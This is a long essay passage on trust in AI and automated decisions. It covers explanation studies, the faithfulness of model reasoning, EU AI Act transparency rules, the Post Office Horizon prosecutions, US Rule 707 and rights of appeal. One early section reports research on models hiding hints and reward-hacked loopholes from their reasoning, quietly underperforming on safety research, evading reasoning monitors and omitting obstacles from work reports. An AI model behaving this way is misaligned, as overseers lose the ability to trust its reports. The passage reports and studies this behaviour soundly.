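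Whether an explanation helps people depends partly on its form. Lumbroso reports that in later work by some of the same researchers, charts of each feature's influence had the same disappointing effect, while examples of similar cases improved people's decisions. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

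These results fit O'Neill's point about assessability. Readers can look up a source or see a contradiction on the page, but a fluent explanation of why the answer is right gives them neither of these ways to check it.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this apparent explanation can omit something that influenced the answer. Researchers test for such omissions by introducing a known influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models were then more likely to answer (A) on new questions, and they justified those answers without mentioning the pattern.

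Anthropic researchers did something similar with newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of the tasks, but in most of the experiments their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

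Those models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The OpenAI study of GPT-6 Astra's quiet underperformance on safety research gives a more mixed picture. The model's reasoning rarely stated a decision to withhold help, but runs in which it expressed some ethical doubt accounted for most of the lost work. The reasoning therefore contained a useful clue, even though it didn't explain what the model was doing.

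This kind of clue may not last. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A bad motive in a model's reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but not finding one is weak evidence that the model has none.

### Reporting what went undone

OpenAI disclosed in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most alignment tests.

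An omission is harder to catch than a false statement. A user can test an agent's claim to have read a file by asking what was in it, but she has no reason to ask whether a file was missing if the agent doesn't mention it. Lumbroso's recording convention addresses this by requiring every report of finished work to name what the agent did not verify, though someone still has to check that the list is complete.

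Lumbroso also asks what a reader needs in order to check an agent's choices. A programming agent might report that it settled a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. It could write the same sentence whether it had a good reason or was just trying to get approval. If it adds that the older version still called a service that no longer exists, a reviewer can check that claim.

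Lumbroso proposes that every important choice an agent makes should come with the condition that would have reversed it. The record of each choice also lists the options, the recommendation, the reasons and the agent's confidence. In one example, an agent designing a phone app recommends a login method in which the app's servers don't check a central list on every request. It would switch to another method if security reviewers wanted to be able to cut off a user's access immediately.

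A reviewer can test this by giving the same model the original task with that requirement added. If the recommendation doesn't change, it may not depend on the stated condition. The reviewer can also change something irrelevant, such as the app's colour scheme. If that changes the recommendation, the record may have left out a reason, or the model may be erratic. Like the experiments with hints, these tests check an explanation against the model's behaviour instead of judging how sensible it sounds.

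Lumbroso has not yet run the test. An audit of records from Lumbroso's own projects also shows that the form can easily fail to serve its purpose. All ten reversal conditions it examined stated what would happen if the choice was wrong, such as a week of extra work, instead of what evidence would show that it was wrong.

People who use a machine's advice may need to keep such records too. Judges in Virginia received a risk assessment for nonviolent offenders, but within the sentencing guidelines they didn't have to explain whether they followed it. Lumbroso cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), which found that Black defendants received sentences 12% to 24% longer than white defendants with the same risk score. Nobody could have discovered this disparity by inspecting the software. Requiring judges to give reasons might not have prevented it, since a judge can invent a reason afterwards,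 but reviewers would have had an explanation to examine in each case.

### What European law requires

Article 50, one of the two main transparency articles in the European Union's AI Act, covers disclosure to the public. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Publishers of AI-written text on matters of public interest must do the same, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

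Article 13 covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The supplier must give the employer instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to interpret its output. Applicants do not receive these instructions, and their right to an explanation comes from a different article. O'Neill might approve of the requirement that the instructions be understandable to their readers.

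Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, although companies whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Article 13 was also due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that May to postpone it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. For now, the Act doesn't entitle employers to know how accurate a hiring chatbot is, although job applicants must already be told that they are chatting with a machine.

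### What to put on the screener's screen

If people can trust only other people, the screener and her employer have to answer for what they do with a score, and they need evidence they can check, including the facts that affected the score, a list of records the tool couldn't open, and a way to change an entry and rerun the tool. Someone who thinks the tool itself can deserve trust will care more about signals of when to stop questioning it, such as its error rate on similar families and a warning when a case is unlike any in its tests. If trust depends on the tool's makers, the developer must tell the screener what only it knows, including failed tests, recent changes and faults like the omissions that OpenAI reported.

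She doesn't have time to read all of this for each call, and if every score comes with a warning, she will soon stop noticing the warnings. The county could show her the two or three facts that mattered most and an honest estimate of how often the tool is wrong in such cases. It could give the test results and the code to an auditor with the time and training to assess them. She would then rely on the auditor, which is reasonable if the auditor doesn't work for the company that sold the tool.

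## Contestability: the power to challenge a machine's decision

Contestability is the power of an affected person to challenge a decision and be heard by someone who can change it. The parents under investigation never see the screener's screen, but suppose they find out that four reports from a hostile former partner raised their score. Knowing what went wrong doesn't help them unless someone at the county has to listen and can change the result.

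### Five steps

A challenge has five steps, and a failure at any one of them can defeat it.

1. The person learns that there has been a decision about her.
2. She gets the grounds for it.
3. She puts her case.
4. Someone with the power to change the decision hears her.
5. If she is right, she gets a remedy.

Michigan failed many people at the first step. Between 2013 and 2015, the state used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, and it sent many of the notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 findings made by the computer alone and found 93% of them wrong. A call centre that takes complaints but can't change a score fails at the fourth step. A court that clears someone's name ten years after she lost her house provides only part of the fifth.

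Whoever runs a machine can verify it without involving the people it affects. The county could audit its screening tool every month without hearing from any parents. A challenge comes from the person affected, who may object to something no audit would count as an error, like the insurance customer who thinks a machine should not be setting premiums at all. Transparency provides the second step and sometimes the first, but not the other three.

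### A sub-postmistress against a computer

Seema Misra ran a post office in West Byfleet, Surrey. Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, kept reporting that money was missing from her branch. By 2008 the reported shortfall was about £74,000. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, charged her with theft. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

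On paper, she could take nearly every step of a challenge. She knew the charge, she had a lawyer and an expert witness, and the jury could have acquitted her. But the grounds she received consisted mostly of a figure from the computer. Her lawyers repeatedly asked the courts for more of Horizon's records, without success. Weeks before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that corrupted branch balances and noted that news of it might affect current court cases, but nobody told the defence.

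An English rule of evidence made her position worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer's statement out of court unless the party relying on it met two conditions, quoted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). There had to be no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use had made the statement inaccurate. The computer also had to have been working properly at the time, or have had only faults that could not have affected the statement.

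In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It thought that certifying complex systems was becoming impractical, and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone typing in the wrong data. The Post Office had supported the change. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* reports that Post Office lawyers told the Commission the old rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, as Horizon was arriving in branches.

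Courts then relied on a presumption they had long applied to devices such as traffic lights, that a machine was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it was sound. Misra needed evidence of a fault to do this, but her prosecutors held that evidence.

Before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six sub-postmasters or staff a year. Computer Weekly reports that the prosecution rate later rose by 766%, and that the Post Office threatened people with prosecution to make them cover shortfalls that didn't exist. Most of those people never had a trial at which they could challenge the computer's figures.

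555 claimants brought a civil case together, and in December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's errors could cause such shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament took the extraordinary step of quashing hundreds more by statute. By 30 September 2026 the Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The department has also announced independent reviews for people whose claims officials turned down for lack of evidence, and for people who think they settled for too little.

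### Choosing a default

A court must admit or exclude a printout even when neither side has proved anything about the computer. It can accept the printout until someone gives a reason to doubt it, as Reid recommended for human testimony, or refuse it until someone gives positive grounds to believe it, as Hume recommended. The presumption is the first policy, and section 69 was the second.

Thimbleby explains in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that the presumption speeds up litigation, spares courts a technical inquiry, and feels natural because computers are so impressive. The ministry warned in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that requiring proof for every device could slow cases down. Few people would want a court to examine the phone network each time a prosecutor produced a text message.

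But Reid's policy is fair only if the person it could harm can discover reasons for doubt. The visitor at the bus stop can see that the woman is holding the wrong map, but Misra had no access to Fujitsu's fault records. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former director of the campaign group Liberty, told the House of Lords that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

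It is less certain that the old rule would have saved Misra. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective who knew how the tills worked could satisfy section 69 for a till roll, with no need for a computer expert. A Fujitsu engineer could surely have done the same for Horizon. The ministry also blames the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and adds that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but section 69 would at least have required somebody to vouch for the system before the jury saw its figures. Anyone who vouched for it in a certificate they knew to be false committed an offence, so there would have been a named person to hold to account.

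The ministry consulted on reform between January and April 2025. It proposed to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, and to exclude what a device records, such as emails and photographs. It would also exclude breathalyser readings, although software helps to produce those too. This exclusion seems partly a matter of convenience, since courts hear many driving cases.

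In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would bring back section 69. A briefing to Parliament on the amendment by the law reform charity JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), argued that AI and deepfakes make such a safeguard more important. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister promised to keep listening, then proposed a redrafted version in March. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservative opposition, said the need to remove the presumption was "now clear", according to Parallel Parliament.

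The minister, Baroness Levitt, seemed to favour another route. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, thought after a meeting that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Baroness Chakrabarti* (2026) also records comparisons he passed on from a letter she had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He remarked that the courts in these countries continue to function.

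Procedural rules could require the prosecution to give notice and hand over fault records, which would have helped Misra a great deal, but they may not be able to change what evidence is admissible. In June the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026), which writes the rules, agreed that they cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also common law, and it still appears to be in place in December 2026, nearly seven years after the High Court's judgment.

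### Rule 707 in the United States

In American federal courts, Rule 702 already requires a party that calls an expert to show that the expert's methods are reliable, including any AI tool the expert used. A party might avoid this requirement by offering the machine's output without an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant committed the crime.

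A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding such output to the standards for experts. The committee responsible released a draft for comment in August 2025, with the Department of Justice dissenting. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains why the committee did not rely on the rule against hearsay, which keeps out second-hand statements. The remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Defenders of the persons-only view make much the same point when they say a machine cannot answer for anything.

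The redrafted rule would require a party to show that the output rests on sufficient data and that the system used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. The party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system met these requirements, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side enough notice to respond fairly. This rule would be stricter than section 69 was, because a system can operate normally and still use a bad method.

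The redraft might nonetheless not have covered Horizon. Commentators had complained that the original phrase, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad, and the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports fears that it would cover location data and surveillance footage. The committee therefore narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence, which it defined as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Horizon, an accounting program that added up stamps and pension payments, arguably did none of these, yet its errors helped send innocent people to prison.

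Another difficulty is that experts are expensive, and the rule would apply to whichever side offers the evidence, including a poor defendant with an AI analysis that clears him.

The committee decided in May 2026 not to send the rule forward, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that no version could take effect for at least three years. At a hearing on 15 October, expert panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

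### What the law demands of automated decisions

Most decisions that people want to challenge never reach court. European and British law gives these people certain rights against the organisation that made the decision.

| Rule | When it applies | What it gives | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view, and a way to contest the decision | In force since 2018 |
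| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | The same, plus information about the decision | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Overseers who can disregard, reverse or stop the system | Due 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, with similarly serious effects | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Doubtful before 2 December 2027 |

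Article 22 prohibits an organisation from making such decisions by machine alone unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The British Act permits them for most data if the organisation provides the safeguards, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Mondaq's *UK Legal Update* (2026) reported in the spring that the British reforms were largely in force. The reforms weaken a person's power to avoid automated decisions but leave her power to challenge them roughly unchanged.

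The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the grounds for it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because her credit was inadequate according to an automated assessment. She asked the firm that made the assessment how it had reached this result.

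The court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, so that she could use her right to contest the decision. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. The firm can't end the challenge just by claiming that an answer would reveal trade secrets. It must then give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs her interests against the firm's. Such a procedure could bring material like Fujitsu's fault records before a judge.

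The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap. An employer could have a manager click "approve" on every rejection and say that a human decided. The court narrowed this gap in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Misra's case would still fall outside the article, since a prosecutor chose to charge her and a jury convicted her, even though they did so because they believed a machine.

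Article 86 is better on this point because it covers decisions that people make with a system's help. It is unclear, however, whether people can use it yet. It is not in the chapter whose requirements EU lawmakers postponed in 2026, so on its face it has applied since 2 August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are in the postponed chapter. A rejected job applicant who invoked it today might win in court, but she could not count on getting an explanation. Article 86 also provides only an explanation, so she would need another law to object to the decision.

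### Building the challenge into the system

An organisation can meet all these duties by providing an email address, even if nobody reads the messages sent to it. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier research to find out what designers could do better. It argues that systems should be open to human intervention throughout their life, including while engineers are still deciding what to build. The features it identifies include interactive controls, explanations, channels for requesting human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. It also recommends practices for developers, such as bringing in people who disagree about the system's purpose and monitoring the system after release.

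Horizon lacked most of this. A sub-postmaster who saw an unexplained shortfall could ring a helpline, but had no button to dispute the figure and stop the system from treating it as a debt. With such a button and a log of every dispute, the Post Office could also have seen how many branches had the same complaint. Many sub-postmasters say helpline staff told them that nobody else was having problems.

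In a later project, *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink and colleagues made a film about an imaginary city where residents can dispute what the city's camera-equipped cars do. They showed it to 17 civil servants who worked with AI and interviewed them. The interviews revealed practical problems, such as how to involve citizens and whether a city has staff who can respond to them. Because this was a design study, it did not measure whether residents would win more disputes or only file more.

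### Few challenges, many successes

Most figures on appeals come from fields where machines and people decide together. In 2023, private insurers that run Medicare Advantage health plans in the United States refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health policy organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. Some insurers use algorithms to review requests, but the figures cover all refusals, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

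Multiplying the two rates shows that appeals overturned nearly 10% of all refusals. If those reversals were right, at least roughly that share of refusals was wrong. The true share could be far higher, because nobody knows how many of the other 88% would have won on appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and so are people whose doctors push hard for them.

Critics conclude that the right to challenge a decision protects very little when so few people use it. A low rate of challenge can also mislead the organisation, which may assume that people who don't challenge its decisions are satisfied with them. Baker Botts reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake, which could mean that fakes are rare or that they go unnoticed.

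One reply is that a challenge can help people who never make one, if the organisation applies the result to similar cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows this both failing and working. From 2015 the government used averaged income data to claim that hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients owed it money, and left them to prove otherwise. Tribunal members repeatedly found that averaging could not establish a debt. The government accepted these losses without appealing and kept sending out demands. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in the Federal Court, and then agreed to refund or cancel debts across the scheme. The 555 Horizon claimants also succeeded by acting as a group, after defendants had lost individually.

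A second objection is that human reviewers tend to defer to the machine, as the experiments with doctors showed, so an appeal may only confirm the original decision. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of this tendency, but awareness may not be enough. Unlike an ordinary check, though, an appeal lets the person affected provide information the machine lacked. For example, parents can show the county that all four reports came from the same man. An organisation can make appeals more effective by having reviewers assess the evidence before they see the machine's score, and by publishing how often they change a decision.

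The hardest objection is that some harms cannot be undone. The public inquiry into Horizon reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and compensation cannot help them. When a decision could do such serious harm, the hearing has to come before the decision takes effect. A benefits office can keep paying someone while she disputes an alleged debt, and a prosecutor can disclose the fault records before charging anyone. This is slower, and it will sometimes let a guilty person keep money for a few more months. Where a decision can't wait, as when a child may be in immediate danger, the best substitute is a very quick review afterwards.

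### Who must do what

The fourth step is essential on the persons-only view, and is the strongest practical demand the view makes. If a machine can't answer for anything, an organisation that lets it make decisions has to name a person who can answer for them and has the authority to reverse them. A clerk who can only read out the score does not qualify.

On Simion and Kelp's artefact-trust view, an accounting system that reports false shortfalls is failing in its function, so it is less trustworthy than its users thought. Refunding one sub-postmaster after a successful challenge does not fix that fault. The operator should also repair or withdraw the system and re-examine its earlier results. The Australian government failed to do this after each of its tribunal defeats.

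People who hold the makers view will ask who pays. In the Lords debate on section 69, Chakrabarti asked what Fujitsu had done to compensate the taxpayer and the victims, according to Parallel Parliament. Liability would give suppliers a reason to look for faults in their systems, but only if victims can get the records they need to prove their case.

These demands are compatible. Misra needed someone at the Post Office who could stop the prosecution. She also needed Horizon repaired and compensation from those responsible. It is hard to see why someone who holds one of the three views should deny her the remedies the other two call for.

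### When the machine is almost always right

Suppose a benefits system makes one serious mistake in every 100,000 decisions, each mistake costs £5,000, and a reviewer catches 70% of them. Checking a decision then saves about 3.5 pence on average, which is too little to justify checking every one.

Hearing appeals costs much less than routine checking, because the people affected pick out the decisions to review. Out of a million decisions, ten will be mistaken. If 1,000 people appeal, including all ten victims, one appeal in 100 is justified, and reviewing each is worth up to £35. Appeals are therefore still worth hearing at error rates far too low to justify routine checking. But this argument still depends on how often the system makes mistakes, and it would fail if the rate were one in a billion.

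Article 22, however, has no exemption for accurate systems, and its duties depend on how seriously a decision affects someone. The Court of Justice required an explanation of the credit assessment without asking how often the assessment was right. Under both, the person is owed a hearing. Hawley's remark about the friend whose promise we treat like a weather forecast suggests why. An organisation that takes away someone's income and refuses to hear her treats her as a thing to be processed, even if its figures are correct.

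Serious decisions can merit a hearing even when the machine is accurate. Accuracy only means that the machine applies its standard correctly, and the person may be objecting to the standard. A benefits claimant, for example, might say that the rule ignores the cost of caring for a disabled child, and even a very low error rate would not address that objection. A sceptic could answer that hearings that never change the outcome waste money that would do more good as benefits. This has some force for small matters, such as a spam filter's decisions, which don't need a tribunal.

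The duty to hear a person who challenges a machine's decision rests on her rights, while how elaborate the hearing should be depends partly on error rates and stakes. Exempting highly reliable systems would also require someone to decide which systems qualify, and that person could be wrong, as the Post Office was when it insisted for years that Horizon was reliable.
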